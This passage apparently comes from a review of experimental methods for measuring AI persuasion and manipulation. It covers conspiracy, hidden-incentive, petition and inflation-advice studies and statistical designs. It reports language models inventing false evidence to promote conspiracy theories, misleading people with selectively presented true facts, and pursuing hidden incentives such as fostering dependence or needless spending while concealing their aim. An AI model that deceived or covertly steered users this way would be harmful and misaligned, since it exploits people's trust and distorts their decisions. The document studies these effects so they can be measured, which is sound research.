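*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing comparison of truthful and unrestricted models. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The model was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

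The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and what share of the claims supporting the theory were false when the model argued for it. The first three rows come from the first three experiments. The other rows come from the fourth, which randomly assigned people to different companies' models.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
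|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

When the models were free to lie, they were about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it roughly two thirds less effective at promoting them but barely changed how well it debunked them. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories when told to promote them, so belief fell by 14 points even among people assigned to hear the case in favour.

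These figures are changes from before to after the conversation, because the experiments had no group without a persuasive chat. Costello and colleagues omitted that group because similar earlier studies had found almost no change after neutral chats. The randomized result is the difference between arguing for and arguing against, which was 25.7 points in the first experiment.

The drop caused by the accuracy instruction is less certain because it was measured by comparing two separately recruited groups. People who talked to the accurate model were 48 on average, and those who talked to the standard one were 59. Costello and colleagues label all results of the accuracy experiment exploratory. Arguing against the theories worked about equally well in both experiments, so a difference between the samples seems unlikely to explain most of the drop. Randomly assigning people to the accurate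 or the standard model would remove this doubt, and the experiment would be cheap to run.

Besides removing lies, the instruction sometimes changed which side GPT-4o argued. In 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to support a theory, it didn't, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64% of the standard version's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop in persuasion largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides. Judging by their figures, weaker persuasion in the remaining conversations seems to have mattered at least as much, though this comparison is rough, because the theories the model still supported may have had more true facts in their favour.

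People also moved towards conspiracy theories when the model told them mostly true things. In the quarter of GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side. The European Commission notes that, in consumer law, the EU's Court of Justice has likewise held that even accurate information can mislead if the way it is presented distorts the consumer's decision.

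A rule against false claims therefore does not prevent all manipulation, and some may remain in the truthful group of such an experiment. A stricter rule would also forbid misleading omissions, but fact-checkers would then have to judge the overall impression a conversation leaves, which is harder than checking claims one by one.

### Hidden incentives and detection scores

An experiment can also vary whose interests the model serves, rather than what it may say. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduced PUPPET, a dataset for which 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness, investing or online privacy. The researchers randomly gave the model a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none. A harmful incentive might be to make the user dependent on the chatbot or to encourage unnecessary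 spending, and a prosocial one might be to promote independence or point out cheaper options. In half of the six conditions, the model also received personal information about the user.

Unlike a truthfulness rule, this design separates the two accounts of manipulation. A prosocial incentive is still hidden, so it might count as manipulation under a strict process account even though the user benefits.

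Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o score every conversation using the instructions from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, then compared the scores with how far each person's belief had moved. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated weakly with belief change (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The other eight scores, which covered qualities such as truthfulness, deception and manipulative strategies, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

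Some of this is expected because the comparison used the size of the change in either direction, so someone who moved away from the model's position counted the same as someone who moved towards it. Ratings on a 100-point scale also vary randomly when people give them twice, which weakens any correlation. The result is still a reason not to use a detector's score in place of measuring effects. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may be good at their own task, recognizing manipulative language.

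Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict people's final ratings directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. But the researchers also gave them each person's starting rating, which by itself helps predict the change, since someone who starts at 95 can't move up by more than 5 points.

### Why cues in transcripts mislead

Researchers can also look for specific manipulative cues in transcripts and check whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour more in the conversations that contained them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) did this for conversations about public policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief and behaviour. Attacks on other groups and attempts to make people doubt their surroundings were associated with larger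 changes in belief.

The model chooses its cues in response to what the person writes, so comparing outcomes across cues doesn't show that guilt backfires or that attacks on other groups work. If the model uses guilt when someone resists, guilt will appear mostly in conversations with people who were never likely to agree.

Suppose a model discusses a petition with 500 receptive people and 500 resistant ones. Without any appeal to guilt, 40% of the receptive people and 5% of the resistant ones would sign, and an appeal to guilt raises both rates by 5 percentage points. The model appeals to guilt with 400 of the resistant people and 100 of the receptive ones. Of these 500 people, 85 (17%) sign, compared with 165 (33%) of the other 500. Guilt appears to halve the number of signatures, even though it increased them.

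Adjusting for people's opinions at the start doesn't solve this, because much of the resistance becomes visible only during the conversation. Adjusting for what they write along the way removes some of the effect being measured, because a person's third message is partly a result of the model's first two. The correlations could also be wrong in the other direction, for example if a model attacks other groups mainly when the user has already complained about them.

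Randomization avoids these problems. Researchers could randomly allow or forbid a category of cue, either once for the whole conversation or before each reply. Akbulut and colleagues randomly varied whether the model had instructions to use manipulative cues, and that comparison supports causal claims better than their correlations do.

### Measures closer to harm

A change in belief can make a person more or less accurate, so where the truth is known, the accuracy of people's final beliefs is a better measure of harm than the size of the change. Costello and colleagues fact-checked the conspiracy theories participants had chosen and rated 91% of them false and 2% true, so a rise in belief nearly always meant a person had become less accurate. For a policy such as a new tax, there may be no correct opinion, but researchers can still ask factual questions about what it costs and who pays.

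For purchases and investments, experimenters can ask people what they want before the conversation and then check whether their choice matches. If someone asks for the cheapest option that meets their needs but buys a premium subscription, the model may have served somebody else's goal. People also change their goals for good reasons, so the useful measure is how many more mismatches occur with the unrestricted model than with the truthful one. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which models with hidden manipulative objectives moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Models given only a hidden objective were nearly as effective as those given explicit psychological strategies.

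Researchers can also reveal what the model was trying to do and ask people whether they stand by their decision. They should ask every group, because some people regret a decision whatever led to it. Others may resent the deception but still like what they chose. A higher rate of regret after unrestricted conversations would suggest that the extra influence depended on people not knowing what the model was trying to do.

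The conspiracy experiments did something similar. After participants heard a model's case for a theory, they read that the model might have lied, and then talked to another model that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had a corrective conversation, and the change in their beliefs persisted. One would expect this difference if persuasion against the theories relied more on sound evidence. But the correction was itself a persuasive conversation, so the results don't show what people would have thought if they had only read that the model might have lied.

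People's impressions of the model are a poor measure of manipulation. In the first experiment, participants considered the model about equally unbiased whether it promoted a conspiracy theory or corrected one, and they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted one.

Harm can also reach people who never talked to the model. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it produced much smaller changes. The largest increase, 8.8 points with Claude, narrowly missed statistical significance. A test of beliefs alone would not have shown this difference.

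### What experimenters may not do

Researchers can't deliberately cause serious harm, even though it is the outcome that matters most for the law and for users. In an ordinary advertising test, the worst likely result of random assignment is that someone sees an unwanted advertisement or misses a useful one. In a manipulation test, the experimenter expects one group to end up worse off and assigns people to it at random. People can't fully consent beforehand, because explaining the deception would spoil the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in such studies is not defensible, so they use low-level, simulated harm as an indicator.

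Other researchers have accepted similar limits. Costello and colleagues warned participants in advance that information in the study might be inaccurate, corrected the false claims before people left, and used mock posts to avoid spreading conspiracy theories. Shen and colleagues excluded self-harm, illegal activity and other high-stakes subjects, and told all participants afterwards about any hidden incentive. They acknowledge that their data may understate how strong manipulation is when more is at stake.

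Small-stakes experiments might overstate the harm a technique would cause in real use, because people may be easier to sway about an invented investment fund than about their own savings, where they have more reason to check what they hear. These experiments can show that a technique changes decisions, but judging whether it would cause significant harm requires other evidence, such as complaints, financial records or medical reports.

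Where a product already exposes people to a risk, researchers can randomize the protection instead. A company could give a random half of its users a chatbot with a stricter truthfulness rule and compare their decisions with the other half's. Nobody would face more manipulation than before, but the company would have to stop the test and protect everyone once it had good evidence that the other half were being harmed.

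## Measuring beliefs, intentions and actions

After someone has talked to a model about a petition, a researcher can ask how convincing the model was, whether the person now agrees with the petition, or whether they intend to sign it. The researcher can also show them the real petition and see whether they sign it. These outcomes can be roughly ordered from opinions about the conversation to actions that require the person to give something up, and advertisers order their outcomes in a similar way.

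| Outcome | In the petition example | In advertising | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated persuasiveness | A reader or another model scores the conversation | Viewers rate an ad | Text that looks convincing may change nobody's mind |
| Stated belief | Agreement with the petition on a scale | Brand lift, a survey of attitudes to the brand in the exposed group and the holdout | People may give the answer they think the researcher wants |
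| Stated intention | "I will sign it" | Intention to buy | Many intentions come to nothing |
| Cheap real act | Signing | A click | It takes seconds and may lead to nothing further |
| Costly or repeated act | Giving money, campaigning, voting | A purchase, or several | It is rare and often happens out of the researcher's sight |

A language model can produce thousands of ratings without any participants, but in the hidden-incentive experiment described earlier, such ratings correlated only weakly with changes in belief. They were more informative in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026). Participants chose between two funds tracking the same imaginary index, one of which left the investor with less money whatever the market did. Compared with no advice, a chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of participants who chose that fund by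 23.6 percentage points, and one promoting the worse fund lowered it by 29.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini rated each transcript for persuasiveness, and its ratings were strongly associated with whether the chatbot succeeded. But GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbot's advice, so the ratings may be biased towards its own style. Such ratings could help researchers decide which prompts to test on people, but they can't replace those tests.

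Surveys of belief have a different problem, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who has just spent seven minutes hearing a model praise a petition can guess why the next question is about that petition, and may agree out of politeness. Giving the control group a neutral chat about recycling doesn't remove this effect, because that chat contains no such hint. To reduce it, researchers can mix the question with others on many subjects, or ask it again weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated. They can also tell a random subset of participants which answer they hope for. If that barely changes the answers, politeness probably explains little of the uplift.

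A stated intention reflects both what a person believes and their forecast of what they will do, and people are often too optimistic in these forecasts. Measuring real actions avoids the forecast, but participants may still act out of politeness. For example, someone in a paid study may sign a petition because signing seems to be part of the job. Asking for a real name and email address makes this less likely. Actions that take little effort can also mislead researchers, as clicks mislead advertisers. Many of the people who clicked on eBay's search ads were going to the site anyway, and many people who click on an ad never buy anything.

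### Real petitions and real money

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of models' effects on actions. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults gave 17,950 responses. Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes on average. In the treatment groups, the model had instructions to persuade the person to sign a real petition without revealing this aim. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. About a fifth of participants were in the control group, where the model discussed a neutral topic such as fluoride or artificial sweeteners.

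Everyone then had the chance to sign. To do so, participants went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and clicked a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, not those who said yes and then closed the page.

In the first experiment, in September 2025 with 8,000 participants, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026 with 9,950 participants, the increase was 19.7 points. The second experiment used newer models, some different petitions, and new prompts designed to get people to act. The new prompts probably explain only part of the larger effect, because the effect of one prompt used in both experiments, which told the model to give facts about the issue, also rose, from about 12 to about 16 points.

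The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants received a bonus of between 50 pence and £4 and could give part of it to the organization. Those who had talked to a persuasive model gave 8 pence more, or 4.9 percentage points more of the bonus. Participants could also raise money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click, and those who had talked to a persuasive model made 2.3 more clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when a single petition, about child poverty, was excluded. At the end, participants could redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Persuasive conversations increased the share who left it with the original organization by 11.3 percentage points. In the second experiment, the equivalent effect on where people directed a 25-pence donation was 6.1 points.

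The models' greater success with signatures than with donations may have as much to do with what they asked for as with the cost of donating. They were instructed to win signatures, not donations. In the charity experiment described earlier, where Claude asked for money directly, people gave 21.3 pence more out of £1.

These results measure efficacy and do not isolate manipulation, but the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, gives a hint about it. One prompt had the model lead people through a series of small commitments, and another had it ask them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing, which are both closer to pressure than listing facts is. The prompt to give facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, and the other seven strategies raised it by about 20 points on average, so the model achieved most of the effect without the psychological techniques.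 The facts may not all have been true, since a similar prompt made models less accurate in the *Levers* experiments. The model also hid its purpose in every condition.

### Whether attitudes predict actions

Most studies of persuasion by models measure only attitudes, which would be less of a problem if the methods that changed attitudes most also changed actions most. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this by comparing each condition's effect on support for the petition with its effect on signing it. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

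With only 15 data points in the first experiment and eight in the second, neither correlation can be estimated precisely. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. If the underlying correlation is the same in both experiments, pooling them narrows the interval to between −0.37 and 0.51. A very strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. Even these intervals may be too narrow, because the 15 conditions share five models and three kinds of prompt and so are not fully independent.

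Chance also weakens the correlation. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so its signing rate could easily be off by four points, enough to obscure a pattern across conditions. The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, and the strategies' effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. A test of whether these effects differed gave a statistic of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected from chance alone. This suggests roughly two thirds of the variation between strategies was real, which should have been enough to reveal a very strong relationship.

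Other results from the same experiments are more informative than those correlations. Participants reported how much they had learned from the conversation, and across conditions these reports correlated at 0.87 and 0.85 with the effect on support for the petition, but at −0.15 and −0.16 with the effect on signing. A strong relationship was therefore detectable even with so few conditions, as the results for attitudes show. The prompt to give facts about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes in the second experiment and the smallest effect on signing. Some strategies had no detectable effect on support for the petition, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points.

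A developer who measured only how those strategies affected attitudes would have called some of them harmless and picked the wrong one as the most dangerous. That is a good reason to measure actions, whatever the exact correlation. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition, who could sign without changing their minds.

The correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so within a single condition, the people whose support rose most may still have been the most likely to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues examined this relationship without a prior plan in the first experiment but preregistered the analysis for the second, which makes it less likely that their result came from trying many comparisons.

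### Advice that changes what people do with a belief

A conversation can also change behaviour by changing what people conclude from a belief they already hold. Someone who expects prices to rise might buy a car now, before it gets more expensive, or save money to cover higher bills. A language model that recommends one of these could affect the person's spending without changing their expectation about prices.

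Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) tested this with about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 in *What Would Jeeves Do?*. They randomly assigned people to four groups. One group learned the actual past rate of inflation, another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and a control group did neither. They planned for 1,250 people in each of two groups and 750 in each of the others, according to the trial's registration, *Information Delivery Formats and Economic Decision-Making* (2026).

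This design varies beliefs and advice separately. The researchers randomly assign information about past inflation to shift people's expectations, then measure how much spending changes for each percentage-point change in expected inflation. Economists call this the pass-through from beliefs to actions. Comparing the pass-through with and without the conversation shows how the advice changes it.

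In an invented example, people who learned the true inflation rate expect 3% inflation, and people who didn't learn it expect 5%. Without the AI, the group that expects 5% plans to spend $40 a month more than the group that expects 3%, so the pass-through from expected inflation to planned spending is $20 per point. With the AI, the two groups still expect 3% and 5%, but the group that expects 5% now plans to spend $20 a month less than the other group, so the pass-through is minus $10 per point. A survey that measured only expected inflation would show no effect from the AI.

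In the real experiment, people mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended cutting back. This advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending. The conversation largely didn't change their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations of it or their understanding of economic concepts. A test that measured only these would have missed the AI's influence on spending. Cutting back may have been good or bad for a given household, so the change in spending alone doesn't show whether the AI manipulated people.

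### The persuasion rate

Uplifts in different actions are hard to compare. If 90% of people would do something anyway, no message can raise the share by more than 10 percentage points, whereas an action that few people would take leaves plenty of room. Economists often adjust for this with the persuasion rate, which estimates how many of the people who received a message and would not otherwise have acted did so because of it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give it as

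f = (y_T − y_C) / [(e_T − e_C)(1 − y_0)]

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would act if nobody received it. The formula gives a proportion, which economists usually report as a percentage.

In the petition example, 30% sign after the conversation and 20% sign in the holdout. Everyone in the treatment group talks to the model and nobody in the holdout does, so e_T − e_C is 1. The 20% who would sign anyway leave 80% to persuade:

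f = (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 × 0.80) = 0.125

The persuasion rate is 12.5%. The same calculation gives 47% for the e-book experiment described earlier. The neutral chatbot's result of 26.8% left 73.2% of people to persuade, and the persuasive chatbot added 34.4 points, which is 47% of 73.2.

The adjustment can reverse a comparison between groups. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a women's clothing retailer that randomly varied how many catalogues its customers received. Extra catalogues raised the number of purchases by 14% among occasional customers and 5% among frequent ones. But the persuasion rate, calculated from the share who bought anything, was 4.3% for occasional customers and 7.0% for frequent ones.

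Low exposure also raises the persuasion rate. In an invented example from the same survey, a mailing increases turnout by one percentage point in a population where 80% would have voted anyway, and only 10% of the treatment group receives it. The persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. When researchers have to guess the exposure, the result depends heavily on the guess. Assuming that everyone in the treatment group received the mailing would cut the rate to 5%.

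Jun and Lee (2018) point out in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that the formula can give a rate above 100% when only some people are exposed. Suppose a company offers a chatbot to half its users, and only 10% of those users open it. None of the people who open it would otherwise have signed the petition, and all of them do. Half of the other 90% sign regardless. Then 55% of the treatment group signs, compared with 45% of the holdout, and the formula gives a persuasion rate of 0.10 / (0.10 × 0.55), or 182%. The true rate among people who opened the chatbot is 100%. The error arises because the formula divides the effect on people who opened the chatbot by the share of the whole population who would not have signed without it, rather than the share of those who opened it.

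Even with full exposure, the formula gives the correct persuasion rate only if the conversation puts nobody off. In both invented populations from the table of customer types, 80 of every 100 people would not have signed without the conversation. In population A, the conversation persuades 10 of those 80, or 12.5%. In population B, it persuades 25 of them, or 31%, but it also puts off some people who would have signed. The formula gives 12.5% for both. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024) shows that when a message may put some people off, the formula gives only the lowest persuasion rate consistent with the data.

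They also define a backward persuasion rate, which is the share of people who acted that would not have done so without the message. In the petition example, 30% signed and at least 10 percentage points of that came from the conversation, so the backward rate is at least one third. This rate is more useful for investigating past harm. Under the EU's AI Act, it matters whether people took decisions they would not otherwise have taken, and the backward rate estimates how often that was true among those who took the decision.

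Plain uplift is still the better measure of total harm, because a model that persuades half of a tiny group changes fewer decisions than one that persuades a twentieth of everybody. If researchers publish the share of people who acted in each group and the share who actually had the conversation, readers can calculate either measure.

### Measuring again after weeks

Most persuasion experiments measure the outcome minutes after the conversation, when the arguments are fresh. In the *Levers* experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the later comparison with human persuaders, about 15% remained after five to ten months. How long to wait before measuring depends on the decision. If a conversation about a candidate takes place six weeks before an election, the effect on polling day matters most. If someone signs a contract during the conversation, the immediate effect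 matters most, because they will still have signed it even if the belief fades.

Researchers should follow up the holdout at the same time as the treatment group. Some people would have signed the petition a week later without the conversation, just as some customers who buy after seeing an advertisement would have bought the following week anyway. If the holdout's signing rate catches up with the treatment group's, the conversation only changed when people signed.

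Some participants don't return for the follow-up. Suppose the uplift right after the conversation is 10 points among all participants and 6 points among those who return a month later. By then, the uplift among those who returned has fallen to 3 points. Half of the effect has lasted in this group, but dividing 3 by 10 would give 30%. Researchers should therefore calculate the remaining share using the same people at both times, and report a confidence interval for it, because the ratio of two uncertain numbers can be very uncertain.

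Dropout distorts results more when it differs between groups. If a pushy model annoys some people into quitting, those who remain will look easier to persuade than the original group was. The holdout loses nobody for that reason, so the two groups are no longer comparable. Researchers should report dropout for each group and compare the starting opinions of those who stayed, though the groups may still differ in ways the researchers didn't record.

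Researchers can, however, calculate how much dropout could distort a result. In the first petition experiment, 4.0% of participants dropped out after random assignment. If the same percentage left each group, and every dropout in the treatment group would have refused to sign while every dropout in the control group would have signed, the effect would fall from 12.8 percentage points to about 8 (0.96 × 12.8 − 4.0). In the second experiment, where 2.9% dropped out, it would fall from 19.7 points to about 16. Dropout on this scale cannot explain the results. If 40% of people failed to return for a follow-up, the same calculation would allow almost any answer, including a large effect in the opposite direction.

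Evaluators can reduce dropout by paying people to return, or by measuring outcomes that don't require them to return. In American experiments on voter turnout, researchers check public records to see whether each person they assigned to a group voted. DellaVigna and Gentzkow note that this avoids the biases of asking people whether they voted. It also largely solves the dropout problem, since the records cover people who would have ignored a follow-up survey. An evaluator could do the same with purchases, cancelled subscriptions or donations, if participants agree at the start to give access to those records.

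## From a forced conversation to real exposure

Participants in a paid experiment have to talk to the model to finish the survey and get paid, while members of the public can ignore the invitation or leave after the first line. Chen and colleagues borrow the political scientist John Zaller's two steps of persuasion, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments on chatbots measure only the second step. The conversations that raised petition signing by 12.8 and 19.7 points would raise it far less across a town where one resident in a hundred agreed to have one.

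### Being offered a conversation and having one

Suppose a company randomly invites half of 10,000 people to discuss the petition with its chatbot, and 30% of those invited do. In the other half, the holdout, 10% discuss the petition with the chatbot without being invited. The petition is signed by 22% of the invited people and 20% of the holdout.

The 2-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the person takes it up. It compares everyone who was invited, including the 70% who ignored the invitation, with everyone who wasn't. Leaving out the people who ignored it would bring back selection bias.

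The company may also want to know how much the conversation itself changed. In this example, 10% of people talk to the chatbot with or without an invitation (statisticians call them always-takers) and 70% don't talk to it either way (never-takers). The remaining 20% are compliers, who talk to it only if they get an invitation. If the invitation can influence people only by starting a conversation, it makes no difference to the always-takers or the never-takers, so the whole 2 points must come from the compliers:

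intention-to-treat effect = share of compliers × complier effect

The share of compliers equals the difference in take-up between the groups. In the notation used for the persuasion rate, where y is the share who act and e the share who receive the message, this gives

complier effect = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) = (0.22 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10

The conversation therefore raised the signing rate by 10 percentage points among compliers. The same calculation gave the effect per exposed user in the Facebook retailer's campaign.

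The formula depends on several assumptions besides random assignment. The invitation must change how many people talk to the chatbot, and there must be nobody who would talk to it only if they were not invited. One person's invitation must not affect another person's decision, as it might if people share screenshots of their conversations. The invitation must also have no effect except by getting people to talk to the chatbot, and this assumption often fails.

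A text message that offers to answer questions about a petition also tells people that the petition exists. Suppose 1% of recipients reply and the conversation raises signing by 5 points among them, which adds 0.05 points across all recipients. If the text alone leads one recipient in a thousand to sign, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.15 points. Dividing that by the 1% reply rate gives a complier effect of 15 points, three times the true one. Texts can also put people off. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) quotes a voter in Cleveland who sometimes got five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". If the text instead stops one recipient in a thousand from signing, the formula gives minus 5 points, even though the conversation persuades people to sign. These errors are larger when the reply rate is lower, because the formula divides by a smaller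 number.

The intention-to-treat effect is correct in all these cases, because it is meant to include the invitation's own effect. It is the right measure of what a campaign achieved. To isolate the conversation's effect, the experimenter could send the holdout a text about the same petition that doesn't offer a chat.

### Placebo advertisements and ghost ads

Low take-up also makes results noisier. If an advertisement reaches 3% of the people in an experiment, the other 97% add only chance variation to the comparison. Advertisers would rather compare the people who saw the advertisement with the people in the holdout who would have seen it, but they need a way to identify the second group.

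An advertiser can show the holdout group a placebo, usually a public-service advertisement for a charity, wherever the treatment group would see the real advertisement. The advertiser then compares the people who saw the placebo with the people who saw the real advertisement. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2016) cites an earlier experiment in which this method made the estimate 31% more precise, the same gain as increasing the sample size by 110%.

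However, somebody has to pay for the charity's advertisements, and modern advertising platforms undermine the comparison. A platform's software learns who tends to click on each advertisement and shows that advertisement to more people like them. Johnson and colleagues imagine a test in which the treatment group sees advertisements for Christian Louboutin shoes and the holdout sees advertisements for a sea turtle charity. The software would pick out shoe lovers in the treatment group and nature lovers in the holdout. The shoe lovers would have bought more Louboutin shoes even without the advertisements, so the comparison would overstate the advertisements' effect.

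Ghost ads avoid both problems. As in the Facebook experiments, people in the holdout see the advertisement that would have filled the slot without Louboutin's. The platform also runs a simulated auction that includes the Louboutin advertisement, and records a "ghost" impression each time that advertisement wins. The advertiser can then compare the people in the holdout who have ghost impressions with the people who saw the Louboutin advertisement.

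In practice, a website can reject an advertisement after the platform has chosen it, so the ghost log may include people who would never have seen it. Johnson and colleagues therefore developed predicted ghost ads, in which the platform runs the simulated auction for both groups before the real one and flags everyone for whom the advertisement wins. The estimate is again a complier effect, this time among flagged users:

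(average outcome of flagged treatment users − average outcome of flagged holdout users) / share of flagged treatment users who saw the advertisement

They warn against comparing people who saw the advertisement with people in the holdout whom the software only predicted would see it. If the software predicts 10% too many, an analyst might compare 1,000 treatment users with 1,100 holdout users and have no way to tell which 100 don't belong.

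They tried the method on an online sports retailer's campaign, which showed advertisements to people who had already visited the retailer's product pages and were therefore likely to buy anyway. In the treatment group, 99.9% of the users flagged by the simulation saw the advertisement, and only 3.2% of the users who saw it had not been flagged. The campaign increased sales by 10.8%.

Only the first advertisement is fully comparable between the groups. If it prompts someone to visit the shop, the platform may then show that person more advertisements, while the matching person in the holdout doesn't make the visit and so gets fewer ghosts. Comparing people who saw ten advertisements with people who have ten ghosts would therefore be biased.

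### Logging what a chatbot would have done

A researcher can use the placebo method by advertising a chat without naming the subject, then randomly choosing the subject once someone has started to type. Take-up is the same in both groups because nobody knows which conversation they are accepting. However, people who respond to an offer of a chat may differ from people who would respond to an offer to discuss the petition.

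For a chatbot that people already use, the equivalent of ghost ads is to log when a holdout user's conversation would have triggered the persuasive behaviour. For example, a bookseller's chatbot might push sponsored titles. When a customer in either group asks for a recommendation, a program checks whether a sponsored title fits the request and, if so, flags the customer before the model writes its reply. Flagged customers in the treatment group then get the sales pitch, while those in the holdout get an ordinary recommendation. The bookseller compares what flagged customers in the two groups bought after they were first flagged.

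Suppose each group has 100,000 customers, 20% of whom would buy a sponsored title without any pitch. The program flags 2% of all customers in each group, and the pitch raises the purchase rate among flagged customers by 5 percentage points. Across all customers, the effect is only 0.1 points, smaller than the standard error of about 0.18 points, so chance could easily hide it. Among the 2,000 flagged customers in each group, the effect is 5 points and the standard error is about 1.3, which makes the effect easy to detect.

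As with advertisements, the groups are fully comparable only up to the first flag. A customer who dislikes the pitch may stop asking for recommendations, while a similar customer in the holdout keeps asking and is flagged more often. The flag must also depend only on what the customer has written and done so far. If it also depended on the model's reply, the program would flag different kinds of people in the two groups.

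The method is harder to apply when the treatment is a whole new model, because the two versions may differ from the first word. A company could flag users when they first mention an election, but someone who found the new model unhelpful with recipes may have left before then, so the flagged users in the two groups may not be comparable. Comparing everyone in both groups avoids this bias but makes the estimate noisier. The company would also keep records of who discussed politics and when, which are sensitive even if nobody reads the conversations.

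### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both of Zaller's steps. In two experiments with 10,417 people in total, their chatbots had roughly matched the effect of the videos and campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, about 5 points of the effect remained after five weeks for both the chatbot and the video. They then estimated what it would cost to get the public to watch a video or chat with a chatbot.

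Chen and colleagues priced the advertisement at $50 per 1,000 showings, the figure campaign professionals gave them for YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip. They also asked 12 experts how much of an effect measured in a survey would remain in a real campaign. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. They used 1%, because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05 points, or one voter persuaded per 2,000 showings, which would cost $100.

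For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to: an advertisement on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram; a Meta advertisement offering $1 for a conversation; and Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. They assumed each conversation would have the full 5-point effect, so 20 conversations would persuade one voter. The table adds a row in which the advertisement keeps the median expert's 14%.

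| Method | Cost per showing or conversation | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| YouTube ad, 14% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.7 points | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta ad | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot's advantage disappears with the 14% figure. The advertisement only has to keep slightly more than 2% of its survey effect to become cheaper than all three chatbot methods. The result also depends on the price of the advertisements, which Google's own figures put at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings. That price would reduce the $100 to between $5 and $16 even if only 1% of the effect survived.

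Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they heavily discounted the advertisement's effect but did not discount the chatbot's, and that Prolific participants engaged more with the chatbot than Meta users did. With the paid Meta advertisement, the user wrote nothing in 59% of conversations. The $53 estimate counts the 102 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message. Counting only the 73 with at least two raises it to about $73. If the chatbot, like the advertisement, kept 14% of its survey effect, the cost would be roughly $340 to $530. That discount may be too large, since people who choose to chat are already attentive, but nobody has measured the right discount for either method. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their answer to a question about immigration policy, which doesn't mean they would change their vote.

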